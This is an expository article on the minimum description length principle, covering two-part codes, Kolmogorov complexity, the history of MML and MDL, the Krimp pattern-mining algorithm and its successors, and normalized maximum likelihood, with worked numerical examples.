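# Minimum description length and two-part codes as tests of what counts as a regularity in data

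## What does it mean to say that a regularity is a shorter description?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of drawing general conclusions from limited data. It equates finding a regularity in data with finding a way to describe the data in fewer symbols than it takes to write them out. A person using MDL to choose among competing hypotheses, such as probability distributions or curves through a set of points, picks the one that requires the fewest bits in total to state both the hypothesis and the data with its help. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. Statisticians use it mostly to decide how complex a model should be, for instance how many terms a fitted curve should have. It can also serve as a general test for distinguishing pattern from noise in data.

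Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from three strings of 0s and 1s, each 10,000 digits long. They begin as follows:

- the repeating string: 00010001000100010001…
- the coin-toss string: 01110100110100100110…
- the four-to-one string: 00011000001010100000…

The repeating string is 0001 written 2,500 times. That sentence is a full description, since anyone who reads it can write out all 10,000 digits. The coin-toss string records the tosses of a fair coin, and there seems to be no way to describe it fully except by listing its digits.

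The four-to-one string contains exactly four times as many 0s as 1s. This is also a regularity, but a statistical one. Stating it does not fully describe the string, because a description must allow exact reconstruction and a great many strings have the same proportions. One way to identify the string is to give its position in a dictionary-order list of every 10,000-digit string with 2,000 1s. The list has fewer than $2^{7213}$ entries, so the position takes at most 7,213 binary digits. Even with a sentence added to state the rule, the total is far below 10,000 digits.

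The repeating string also has a statistical regularity: one digit in four is a 1. Someone who noticed only that, and used the same method, would need about 8,100 bits to describe the string. Noticing the repetition shortens the description to a line of text. The length of a description therefore measures how much regularity someone has found so far, and a shorter description may still turn up.

Other kinds of regularity also shorten a description. Suppose a table lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. A second-degree polynomial relates the two columns, so it is enough to record its coefficients, the heights, and the differences between the measured and predicted times, which are small and take few digits. Similarly, English text has a shorter description given a grammar, because most sequences of words are not sentences.

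### Codes and probabilities

To compare descriptions, we have to measure them in the same unit, which requires a code. A code is a rule, agreed beforehand, that assigns a string of bits (a codeword) to each possible message. The description length of a message is the number of bits in its codeword. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives an example with three symbols. Writing a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11 makes a prefix code. Writing c as 01 instead does not, because 0 is the beginning of 01, and the string 010 could then mean ab or ca. With a prefix code, the reader always knows where one codeword stops and the next starts. This restriction doesn't make descriptions longer, because for every code whose joined messages have only one reading, there is a prefix code with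 the same codeword lengths.

Short codewords are scarce. If 0 is a codeword, no other codeword may begin with 0, and half of all binary strings are gone. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of length $L$ uses up a fraction $2^{-L}$. In a prefix code these shares never overlap, so they cannot add up to more than the whole:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1.$$

Kraft's inequality is the requirement that the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords in a binary prefix code be at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths. The code for a, b and c, with lengths 1, 2 and 2, reaches the limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

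Probabilities obey the same kind of constraint, because they too must add up to 1. Any prefix code therefore defines a probability distribution that gives each message $x$ the probability $2^{-L(x)}$. (If the total falls short of 1, the remainder goes to an imaginary outcome that never happens.) In the other direction, any distribution $P$ yields a code in which $x$ takes $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, rounded up. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome of probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Rounding adds at most one bit in total, because one codes the whole data set as a single message.

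A coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/5 corresponds to a code in which each 0 takes about 0.32 bits and each 1 about 2.32 bits. This code describes the four-to-one string in 7,219 bits. That is a few bits more than it takes to give the string's position in the list, because the code also has to reserve codewords for strings with other proportions.

The distribution is used only to assign code lengths, so one can use this code without believing that a biased coin produced the string. If the data do come from $P$, the code with lengths $-\log_2 P(x)$ has the smallest expected length of all codes, and for a large sample of independent observations it will almost certainly have the smallest actual length too.

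### Why most strings cannot be compressed

Compression tells us something about data because few strings can be compressed much, as a counting argument shows. There are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ binary strings shorter than $n-c$ bits that could serve as their descriptions. Under any code, then, fewer than one string in $2^c$ has a description that saves more than $c$ bits. For $c = 20$, that is under one in a million. A fair coin makes all strings of a given length equally likely, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on the record of its tosses is also under one in a million.

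A short description of some data thus places them in a tiny subset of everything one might have observed. The strings with four 0s to each 1 make up less than one in $2^{2787}$ of the strings of their length. Grünwald extends the argument from fair coins to any source and calls the result the no-hypercompression inequality. If data come from a distribution $P$, the probability that another code describes them in at least $k$ fewer bits than the code for $P$ is at most $2^{-k}$.

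All of this holds only if we fix the code before seeing the data. If we choose it afterwards, we can assign the codeword 1 to whatever string appeared, and so describe 10,000 coin tosses in a single bit without having found any regularity in them.

Less blatant versions of the same mistake are common in science. Chris Wallace, a computer scientist who later developed a close relative of MDL, came across one as a physics student. In *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) recalls a group that found cosmic ray intensity rising and falling with the Earth's orientation to the stars, a result significant at the 1% level. The fit depended on placing the peak within a window of about two hours. But the group would have been just as excited by a peak in any of the twelve such windows in a day, so the probability of finding an exciting peak by chance was closer to one in eight. Wallace put it at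 about one in five after allowing for yearly cycles, double peaks and so on. The effect disappeared over the next year of measurements.

The same arithmetic works in bits. A one-in-a-hundred coincidence corresponds to 6.6 bits, and specifying one window out of twelve takes 3.6. That leaves 3 bits, or one chance in eight. MDL includes the hypothesis in the description length because anyone who chooses a hypothesis after looking at the data must also specify which one they chose.

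### Kolmogorov complexity

Each code so far exploits one kind of regularity chosen in advance. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using a universal programming language as a much more general code. A description of a string $x$ is then any program that prints $x$ and halts, and the length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$. A one-line loop is enough to print the repeating string. The shortest program for the coin-toss string is almost certainly about as long as the string itself, because the counting argument applies to programs too, so we can do little better than a print command followed by all the digits.

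The digits of π look random, and a code based on how often each digit occurs would save next to nothing. Yet a short program can compute them from an infinite series, and the only part of the description that grows is the number $n$ of digits wanted. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the complexity of the first $n$ bits of π at $O(\log n)$, which means at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of $n$. In a simple prefix code for whole numbers, stating that $n$ is one million takes about 41 bits, and the program adds a fixed amount. Their other example is a string in which each bit comes from the corresponding place in $e^{2.3}$ if the previous bit was a 1, and from $1/\pi$ if it was a 0. Hardly anybody would spot the pattern, but the complexity is again only $O(\log n)$.

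Statistical regularities leave a much longer description. For a coin that gives a 1 with probability $p$, the complexity of the record grows, with near certainty, roughly as $n$ times the entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so compression saves nothing. At $p = 1/5$ the entropy is about 0.72 bits, so long records can be shortened by about 28%, however long they get, and no program does much better.

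$K(x)$ depends on the programming language, but by the invariance theorem, its values in any two universal languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits that does not depend on $x$. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with a compiler placed in front of it. The constant may be large compared with a small data set, and no algorithm computes $K(x)$ for every string. Practical MDL therefore uses narrower codes, such as those built on polynomials, for which a computer can find the shortest description. These codes leave some regular strings uncompressed. For example, a code that uses only digit counts does not compress the digits of π.

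### Origins

Solomonoff had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and wanted a theory of inductive inference. Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 independently arrived at the same measure, and both used it to define randomness. As Wallace summarizes Kolmogorov's definition, data that can be compressed are not random.

Wallace knew nothing of this work until the 1970s. In the mid-1960s he and a master's student, David Boulton, were looking for a principled way to sort samples into natural kinds. Boulton, an engineer, saw theories as compact records of data, and his favourite example was the periodic table. Wallace wanted a proper Bayesian analysis, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it using the data. They argued for some weeks, worked out the mathematics separately, and found that they had reached the same result.

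Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best classification of a set of objects is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measurements. The record describes each class, names the class of each object, and then gives the object's measurements in a code suited to that class. Adding classes always shortens the encoded measurements, so goodness of fit alone cannot determine how many classes there are. The number is limited because each added class must also be described, which lengthens the record. In Bayesian terms, the length of the class descriptions is minus the logarithm of the hypothesis's prior probability, and the most probable hypothesis gives the shortest record.

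They tried their program on measurements of seal skulls from around the world, and it found what looked like six species. These matched expert opinion well, apart from two kinds of error. The program had merged two species that zoologists regarded as one by 2003, and it had split some other species into males and females. The difference between the sexes was a regularity in the skulls, though not the one a taxonomist was looking for.

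This approach is now called minimum message length (MML). *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) gives its general form, in which an explanation of data consists of two binary strings, one that specifies a theory and one that specifies how well the theory fits the data. Rissanen's first paper on MDL, in 1978, also used two-part descriptions. Rissanen took inspiration from Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and from a criterion for choosing between statistical models that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. He had heard of Wallace's work by then but developed his own mostly independently.

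MML and MDL often give similar results in practice, but they treat priors differently. A user of MML writes down a subjective prior over the hypotheses and designs the code to make the expected message as short as possible under that prior. MDL usually aims to keep worst-case regret low, where regret is the number of extra bits a code uses compared with the hypothesis that fits best in hindsight. An MDL calculation may still include a prior, but as a tool for getting short codes rather than a statement of anyone's beliefs. Grünwald sees this as an advantage when everyone knows that all the available hypotheses are false, as with the crude models of word frequency that work well in spam filters. A strict Bayesian would have to assign a total probability of 1 to a set of hypotheses known to be false.

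The original MML paper draws this contrast less sharply. Wallace and Boulton anticipated the complaint that nobody can know the right prior, and answered that they had assumed only a uniform one over the range of values in the data. They argued that the precision to which one states a parameter mattered much more in their formulas than the shape of the prior.

Rissanen also rejected as false the assumption behind most statistical methods that some true distribution, within the family under study, produced the data. He held that the task is "to learn useful properties from the data". Grünwald, who describes his own views as somewhat milder, still uses the assumption as a sanity check, because a method that could not find the true distribution even when it was among the hypotheses should not be trusted in other cases.

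Noise means something different once we stop assuming that the data have a true source. Traditionally, noisy data come from a distribution with high variance. For Rissanen, noise is the number of bits that remain after one encodes the data using a chosen model class, the family of hypotheses under consideration. A different model class might always be found that compresses the same data very well.

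## How does a two-part code separate structure from noise?

A two-part code first states a hypothesis $H$, and then states the data $D$ in a code suited to $H$. The two-part rule is to choose, among all the hypotheses under consideration, the one with the smallest total

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H).$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows $H$. The hypothesis describes the structure, and the $L(D\mid H)$ bits count as noise. A more elaborate hypothesis usually fits the data better, which lowers $L(D\mid H)$, but it also takes longer to state. The best hypothesis is reached when adding one more bit to it would shorten the description of the data by less than one bit.

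When $H$ is a probability distribution, the code for the data has lengths

$$L(D\mid H) = -\log_2 P(D\mid H).$$

Grünwald points out that any other set of code lengths for $H$ would correspond to some different distribution $H'$. The rule could then keep wrongly choosing $H$ on data that came from $H'$, however much data there was.

### What a parameter costs

The four-to-one string from the previous section has 2,000 1s among its 10,000 digits. The simplest hypothesis, a fair coin, has no adjustable numbers, and its code takes 10,000 bits. The code for a coin that gives a 1 with probability $\theta = 1/5$ takes only 7,219 bits, but the reader cannot decode them without knowing $\theta$. Stating a real number exactly could take infinitely many digits, so we have to decide where to round $\theta$.

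Let $\hat\theta$ be the observed frequency of 1s, which is the value that fits best. Using a slightly different $\theta$ lengthens the encoded data by about

$$\frac{n(\theta-\hat\theta)^2}{2\ln 2\;\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}$$

bits. For this string, using 0.21 instead of 0.20 costs 4.4 bits, and using 0.30 costs 371. Now suppose that $\hat\theta$ lies somewhere near 0.2 but not necessarily on a round number. Rounding it to the nearest tenth takes 3.3 bits to state and wastes another 38 on average in the encoded data. Rounding to the nearest hundredth takes 6.6 bits and wastes about 0.4. Rounding to the nearest thousandth wastes almost nothing, but takes 10 bits to state. Hundredths give the shortest total of the three.

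The same balance holds for other sample sizes. Because the waste grows with $n$ times the square of the error, an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ always wastes the same few bits. A much coarser grid wastes many bits on the data, and a much finer one adds digits to the parameter that barely shorten the encoded data. A spacing of $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives about $\sqrt{n}$ possible values, so stating one takes $\log_2\sqrt{n} = \tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits.

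This precision also makes statistical sense. In 10,000 tosses of a coin with $\theta = 1/5$, the frequency of 1s typically differs from 1/5 by about 0.004. The third and fourth decimals of $\hat\theta$ therefore mostly reflect chance variation in the sample, and including them would put noise into the hypothesis.

For a model class with $k$ parameters, the total comes to

$$-\log_2 P(D\mid\hat\theta) + \frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$$

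plus a term that does not grow with $n$. Roos, in the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016), credits this result to Rissanen's 1978 paper and points out that the same two terms make up the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published that year. Rissanen later proved that the price is not a peculiarity of two-part codes. For almost every source in the class, any code designed to work for the class as a whole has to pay it. The calculations below leave out the constant term.

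### When a parameter is worth stating

The biased-coin code uses 7,219 bits for the four-to-one string and about 7 for the parameter, or 7,226 in all, which is 2,774 fewer than the fair-coin code. The rule therefore classifies the proportion of 1s as structure, which takes about 7 bits to describe, and the order of the digits as noise, which takes the other 7,219.

For the coin-toss string, by contrast, the shortest description usually uses a fair coin. Some biased coin will almost always fit better, because the frequency of 1s is unlikely to be exactly one half, but the gain is usually tiny. If the string has 5,050 1s, the best-fitting coin saves 0.7 bits, which is also the average saving from an unneeded parameter. Stating the parameter takes 6.6 bits, so adding it makes the description about 6 bits longer. The fair coin gives the shorter description unless either digit appears at least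 5,152 times, which happens in about one in 400 strings of fair tosses.

A slight regularity may be worth stating only when the sample is large. If 51% of the digits are 1s, the biased-coin model saves 2.9 bits on 10,000 digits, which is fewer than it takes to state the parameter. On 100,000 digits it saves 29 bits, while the parameter still takes only 8.3. The saving from a lasting bias grows in proportion to the number of digits, but the number of bits needed to state the bias grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

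### Noise depends on the model class

A biased coin ignores the order of the digits. A Markov chain can use it, because in a chain of order $k$ the probability of a 1 depends on the $k$ digits before it. There are $2^k$ possible runs of $k$ digits, so the chain has $2^k$ parameters. A chain of order 0 is a biased coin. Here is what the rule makes of the repeating string, 0001 written 2,500 times, with each parameter priced at 6.6 bits and the results rounded:

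| Order | Parameters | $L(H)$ | $L(D\mid H)$ | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 8,113 | 8,120 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 6,887 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 | 5,000 | 5,027 |
| 3 | 8 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 4 | 16 | 106 | 0 | 106 |

(Stating the order and the first few digits takes several more bits, which do not change the ranking.)

In a chain of order 1, a 0 is certain after a 1, but after a 0 the probability of a 1 is only one third. With order 2, only the digit after 00 is uncertain, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This case occurs 5,000 times and takes one bit to encode each time. With order 3, the last three digits always identify the position in the cycle, so the correct next digit always has probability 1. The whole string therefore has probability 1, and the encoded data take no bits. Order 4 fits equally well but has twice as many parameters to state, so the rule selects order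 3.

Goodness of fit alone sets no limit on the chain's order. A chain of order 9,999 can give any string of 10,000 digits probability 1 by having the whole string built into it. The two-part total rules out even order 13, where the parameters alone would take about 54,000 bits, more than five times as many as a list of the digits. For the four-to-one string, assuming it has no pattern beyond its proportions, moving from order 0 to order 1 adds about 6 bits to the total, so the rule stays with order 0.

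The 8,113 bits that count as noise under a chain of order 0 count as structure under a chain of order 3. Both calculations use the same digits and no information about their source. This illustrates Rissanen's view that noise is relative to the models allowed. In traditional terms, a coin that gives a 1 a quarter of the time is a noisy source whatever it produces. But if it produced the repeating string, however unlikely that is, Rissanen would still call the string noiseless, given chains of order 3.

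When the model class contains the source of the data, the structure that a two-part code identifies usually matches the structure of the source. Grünwald notes that if a Markov chain produced the data, the two-part rule will almost certainly select that chain once the sample is large enough, provided the code for hypotheses stays the same for all sample sizes. The second part of the code then corresponds to the randomness of the source. The two can differ when the class leaves out the regularity that matters, as Markov chains of any modest order do with the digits of π. In the foreword to Grünwald's book, Rissanen admits that giving up the search for a true source is "for many, unpalatable".

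Curve fitting follows the same pattern. A polynomial of degree at most $n-1$ can pass exactly through any $n$ points with different horizontal positions, but it then fits their measurement errors too and tends to predict new points badly. Under the two-part rule, $L(H)$ covers the coefficients, and $L(D\mid H)$ covers the vertical distances between the points and the curve, usually in a code based on the normal distribution. With 100 points, each coefficient takes about 3.3 bits. If we also estimate the spread of the errors from the data, an extra coefficient shortens the total only when it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least about 4.5%, while a useless coefficient reduces it by about 1% on average. The rule therefore tends to choose a fairly simple curve that misses most points slightly.

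### Patterns in a table of transactions

A hypothesis can also be a list of patterns, and data miners use the rule in this form to decide which patterns in a large table are worth reporting. In their standard example, shopping baskets, each transaction is the set of items that someone bought together, and an itemset is any set of items that might occur together. The usual search returns every itemset that appears in at least some minimum number of transactions. It finds only a few well-known combinations if the minimum is high, but if the minimum is low, it can return far more itemsets than there are transactions, most of them describing the same transactions repeatedly.

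In *KRIMP*, Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes (2011) look instead for the set of itemsets that gives the shortest description of the whole database. Each hypothesis is a code table that pairs itemsets with codewords. The table always includes each individual item as its own itemset, so it can encode any transaction.

To encode a transaction, the Krimp algorithm goes through the table from the longest itemsets to the shortest. It takes the first itemset that the transaction contains, removes those items, and repeats with the rest until none are left. The chosen itemsets are the transaction's cover, and the encoded transaction consists of their codewords. An itemset that accounts for a fraction $f$ of all the codewords used in the database gets a codeword of $-\log_2 f$ bits. $L(D\mid H)$ is the total length of the encoded transactions. $L(H)$ is the total, over all itemsets in use, of the bits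 needed to list the itemset's items plus the length of its codeword.

Krimp starts with a table of single items. It tries the candidate itemsets one at a time, most frequent first, and accepts a candidate only if it makes the total description shorter. After each acceptance, it checks the itemsets that are now used less often and deletes any whose removal shortens the total further.

The paper's small example has eight transactions: five of {A, B, C}, and one each of {A, B}, {A} and {B}. Applying its formulas at each step gives these lengths in bits:

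| Step | $L(H)$ | $L(D\mid H)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items only | 9.6 | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Add {A, B} | 17.6 | 21.0 | 38.6 |
| Add {A, B, C} | 20.2 | 12.4 | 32.6 |
| Delete {A, B} | 12.9 | 12.9 | 25.8 |

Six transactions contain both A and B, so {A, B} barely passes the test at first. Once the table includes {A, B, C}, that set covers five of the six, and {A, B} is used only once. Deleting {A, B} shortens the table by more than 7 bits but lengthens the encoded data by half a bit, because the remaining transaction needs separate codewords for A and B. The only combination Krimp reports is {A, B, C}.

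On real data the reduction is very large. These are some of the paper's results, with the final length given as a percentage of the length under a code for single items:

| Dataset | Transactions | Candidate itemsets | Itemsets kept | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 5,574,930,437 | 442 | 20.6% |
| Adult | 48,842 | 58,461,763 | 1,303 | 24.4% |
| Pen digits | 10,992 | 459,191,636 | 1,247 | 42.3% |
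| Retail | 88,162 | 4,106,008 | 6,264 | 97.7% |

Krimp compressed the Retail database by only 2.3%, even though it kept more than 6,000 itemsets, so nearly all of the database is noise when itemsets are the only patterns allowed.

A small set of patterns isn't necessarily meaningful, so Vreeken and colleagues ran several checks. In one, they shuffled each of three datasets 1,000 times, swapping items between transactions so that every transaction kept its size and every item kept its frequency. None of the shuffled versions compressed as well as the original. The Nursery dataset, for example, shrank to 45.5% of its single-item length with 260 itemsets, while its shuffled versions shrank to 77.5% on average and needed about 849. Since even shuffled data shrank by more than a fifth, a saving over the single-item code probably isn't enough to show that particular items belong together. The gap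 between the real and shuffled data is better evidence.

They also used the code tables to classify transactions. Krimp builds one table for each class and assigns a new transaction to the class whose table encodes it in the fewest bits. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for learned compression models in general. Over 19 datasets, the Krimp classifier averaged 84.5% accuracy, level with a support vector machine, a standard method built for classification. Always guessing the largest class would have scored 47.8%. The comparison may slightly favor Krimp because the researchers chose the code tables that gave the best accuracy on each dataset. Still, itemsets chosen only for compression evidently contain a good deal of information about how the classes differ.

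Another of their experiments gives a reason for caution in interpreting individual itemsets. On five datasets, they took every itemset that Krimp had chosen off the candidate list and ran the algorithm again. The new tables used entirely different combinations of items, but the final length rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. Different itemsets can evidently describe much the same structure, and whether a particular itemset enters the table depends partly on which others were available.

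It also depends partly on the search. With just six items in the database, there are about $4.9\times10^{87}$ ways to cover a single transaction, counting every possible table and every order of going through it. Krimp examines a tiny fraction of these and cannot guarantee the shortest description. An itemset it rejects early might have been useful combined with one it tried later.

### Later pattern miners

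Krimp needs a complete list of candidates before it starts, which for the Mushroom dataset meant working through 5.5 billion itemsets. Smets and Vreeken's *Slim* (2012) removed this requirement. Slim forms its candidates by merging patterns already in the code table, as Galbrun (2020) explains in the survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*. It generally compresses better than Krimp, works on large and dense databases, and can stop at any time with a usable result.

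In Krimp, $L(H)$ includes the bits that list the codewords, which take up 5.2 of the final 25.8 bits in the small example above. Galbrun describes how Kailash Budhathoki and Jilles Vreeken removed the need for this list in 2015 with DiffNorm, an algorithm for comparing several databases. It uses a prequential code, which starts with equal counts for all the patterns and updates them after each use. The reader can keep the same counts while decoding, so the hypothesis only has to list the patterns.

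Most later work widened the range of patterns a hypothesis can contain. Krimp's patterns involve only items that are present. *Finding Good Itemsets by Packing Data* (Tatti and Vreeken, 2008) treats absence as equally informative, and uses decision trees to encode each item according to which others are present or missing. Its method, Pack, compresses considerably better than Krimp but usually selects many more itemsets. *Mint* (Makhalova, Kuznetsov and Napoli, 2020) deals with tables of numbers, where a pattern is a box that covers a range of values in each column.

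*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding where language-processing systems go wrong. Its patterns can include alternatives, such as "what" together with either "color" or "colour". The code records a pattern's occurrences separately for the inputs a system handled correctly and those it got wrong, which saves bits only if the pattern is noticeably more common in one group. A word that is equally frequent in both groups stays out of the hypothesis, however common it is. Applied to two systems that answer questions about pictures, the method revealed difficulties with counting and spatial orientation, among other things.

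*Seqret* (2025) presents a method for finding sets of rules in sequences of events, where each rule has the form "after these events, expect those". The encoded data record whether each rule came true when its trigger occurred, how long the expected events took to begin, and the gaps between them. This record takes more bits when a rule often fails or its timing varies a lot.

*Hashing for Fast Pattern Set Selection* (2025) argues that the established methods all measure how much of the still unexplained data a new pattern explains, and differ mainly in how they measure it. It proposes counting errors instead of bits, using the number of errors in a reconstruction of the table as a proxy for the more elaborate scores, and speeds up the selection by using small hashed samples.

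Statisticians have developed one-part codes, which encode data with a whole model class at once and have stronger theoretical guarantees. Most pattern miners still use two-part codes, at least for the overall description, partly because one-part codes are hard or impossible to compute for many kinds of pattern. Galbrun and *Seqret* both give the other reason, which is that miners want to see the patterns, and a one-part code yields a length without singling out a hypothesis. With a two-part code, however, someone has to design a code for the patterns by hand. The designer can assign long codes to dull patterns and short codes to interesting ones, which Galbrun remarks invites the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale".

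## How should the hypotheses themselves be encoded?

Under the two-part rule, a hypothesis $H$ determines the code for the data, but we can encode the hypotheses themselves with any code that satisfies Kraft's inequality. By changing that code, we can make $L(H)$ short or long for any given hypothesis.

In the earlier example, the fair coin gave the shorter description of a string of 10,000 digits with 5,050 1s. An arbitrary choice of code for the hypotheses can reverse that result, even if the choice is made before anyone sees the data. Suppose the code gives the coin with $\theta = 0.505$ the codeword 0, the fair coin the codeword 10, and every other coin a codeword that begins with 11. Describing the string then takes 9,999.3 + 1 = 10,000.3 bits with the biased coin and 10,002 bits with the fair coin, so under the rule we conclude that the coin is biased.

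With enough data, such preferences stop mattering, but Grünwald points out that how much is enough depends on the code. If the code may change with the length $n$ of the data, the rule is no longer even guaranteed to find the right Markov chain eventually. For example, we could give codewords only to chains of order $n-1$ whose parameters are all 0 or 1, and make these codewords equally long. The rule would then always choose a chain that reproduces the data exactly, however random they were.

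Rissanen first applied the MDL principle to the choice of code itself, encoding hypotheses so that the total description stays as short as possible in the worst case. This requires laying a grid over the parameters, which is cumbersome and not always feasible. From 1984 on, he developed codes that don't state the parameters at all. Grünwald calls the result, which was largely complete by 1996, refined MDL. It encodes the data in one part, using a single code for the whole model class.

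### The code with the smallest worst-case regret

A universal code for a model class is nearly as short as the best hypothesis in the class, whatever the data. (It is universal only relative to that class. A universal code for biased coins does nothing for the digits of π.) Its regret on a string $x$, measured against the best hypothesis in hindsight, is

$$L(x) - \left[-\log_2 P(x\mid\hat\theta(x))\right],$$

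where $\hat\theta(x)$ is the best-fitting parameter value for $x$. A two-part code is a simple universal code. If the class consists of nine coins, with $\theta$ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, we can say which one fits best in $\log_2 9 = 3.2$ bits, so the regret is 3.2 bits on every string.

No code can have zero regret on every string. For example, two tosses of a coin of unknown bias can give 00, 11, 01 or 10. A coin that always gives 0 assigns 00 a probability of 1, and a coin that always gives 1 does the same for 11, so both strings have a maximum likelihood of 1. For 01 and 10 the best coin is the fair one, which gives each a probability of 1/4. A code with zero regret would therefore need 0 bits for each of 00 and 11, and 2 bits for each of 01 and 10. The Kraft sum of these lengths is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, but it may not exceed 1.

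Suppose we lengthen every codeword by the same number of bits, $C$. The sum becomes $2.5\times2^{-C}$, which falls to 1 when $C = \log_2 2.5 = 1.32$. The strings 00 and 11 now take 1.32 bits each, 01 and 10 take 3.32, and the regret is 1.32 bits on all four. In terms of probabilities, we have divided each maximum likelihood by their sum, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. This is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, which Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987:

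$$P_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{P(x\mid\hat\theta(x))}{\sum_y P(y\mid\hat\theta(y))}.$$

The sum runs over all data sets $y$ of the same size as $x$.

No code has a smaller worst-case regret than NML, which has a regret of exactly $C$ on every string. Because the NML probabilities already add up to 1, any other distribution must give at least one string a lower probability than NML does. Its code for that string is longer than the NML code, so its worst-case regret is larger than $C$.

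This argument makes no assumption about where the data came from. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, also use it to explain how the code prevents overfitting. Adding hypotheses to a class cannot worsen its best fit to our data. But the NML probabilities must still sum to 1, so a class that fits nearly everything well cannot give a high probability to any particular data set.

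### Parametric complexity

The constant $C$ is the parametric complexity of the model class $\mathcal{M}$ for samples of size $n$:

$$\text{COMP}_n(\mathcal{M}) = \log_2 \sum_x P(x\mid\hat\theta(x)).$$

An NML code length is therefore the sum of $-\log_2 P(x\mid\hat\theta(x))$, which measures how badly the best hypothesis fits the data, and the complexity, which measures how many different data sets the class can fit well. To choose between two classes, one computes this sum for each and picks the class with the smaller total. Grünwald interprets the complexity as the amount of structure in the data, relative to the class, and the first term as the noise.

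The complexity is also the logarithm of a count, roughly the number of hypotheses the data can distinguish. For a finite class, this count equals the number of hypotheses minus the sum, over all hypotheses, of the probability that data from one will fit another better. With the nine coins, the count is only 3.4 for ten tosses, because neighboring coins often produce similar results. By 1,000 tosses it is almost exactly nine. The two-part code uses 3.2 bits to specify the coin at any sample size, while the NML code's regret is 1.7 bits for ten tosses and approaches 3.2 as more tosses make the coins easier to tell apart.

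The class of all biased coins is infinite, but we can count it in the same way. All strings with the same number of 1s have the same maximum likelihood, so for 10,000 tosses the sum needs only 10,001 terms instead of $2^{10{,}000}$:

$$\sum_{m=0}^{n}\binom{n}{m}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{n-m}.$$

It comes to 126, so the complexity is $\log_2 126 = 7.0$ bits. At this sample size, the whole range of biases effectively contains about 126 distinguishable values.

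With continuous measurements, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension for each number in the data. For 100 points in the plane, it has 200 dimensions. Statisticians usually avoid this integral by grouping data sets according to their best-fitting parameters, as we just did with the coin. But the continuous data sets that share an exact value of $\hat\theta$ usually have a total volume of zero, so the obvious proof that this shortcut works fails. People used it anyway, and Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi (2024) later proved that it gives the right answer in *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models*.

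For large samples there is also an approximation, which Rissanen derived in 1996. If a class has $k$ parameters and is suitably well behaved,

$$\text{COMP}_n(\mathcal{M}) \approx \frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

$I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, a $k\times k$ matrix that measures how sharply the data can distinguish nearby parameter values. For a coin it is a single number, $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of 1s typically varies by 0.005. When $\theta = 0.01$ it varies by only 0.001, so we can distinguish coins in that region at about a fifth of the spacing. The integral adds up these densities over the whole range and comes to π. The approximation is then

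$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{10{,}000}{2\pi} + \log_2\pi = 5.32 + 1.65 = 6.97 \text{ bits},$$

against an exact value of 6.98.

The cruder penalty of $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ was 6.64 bits. The refinement makes little difference here: for the rule to choose the biased-coin class over the fair coin, one digit must now appear at least 5,156 times instead of 5,152. But it removes the need to choose a grid or decide which coins get short codewords.

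### Mixtures and predictions

NML is often hard to compute, and other universal codes come close to it. One is the Bayesian mixture code, which averages the probability of the data over all hypotheses, weighted by a prior $w$:

$$P_{\text{Bayes}}(x) = \int P(x\mid\theta)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

For a finite or countable class, the integral is a sum, and the mixture code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior, because the two-part code uses only the largest term of the sum. The two-part code reserves a codeword for the same data under each hypothesis, although the sender needs only the shortest.

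The mixture code also splits into a fit term and a complexity term. For coins and many other standard classes, its regret is approximately

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2\sqrt{\det I(\hat\theta)} - \log_2 w(\hat\theta).$$

Unlike the complexity in NML, this amount depends on the values of the best-fitting parameters. The dependence disappears if $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, which is called Jeffreys' prior. The regret then matches the large-sample formula for NML.

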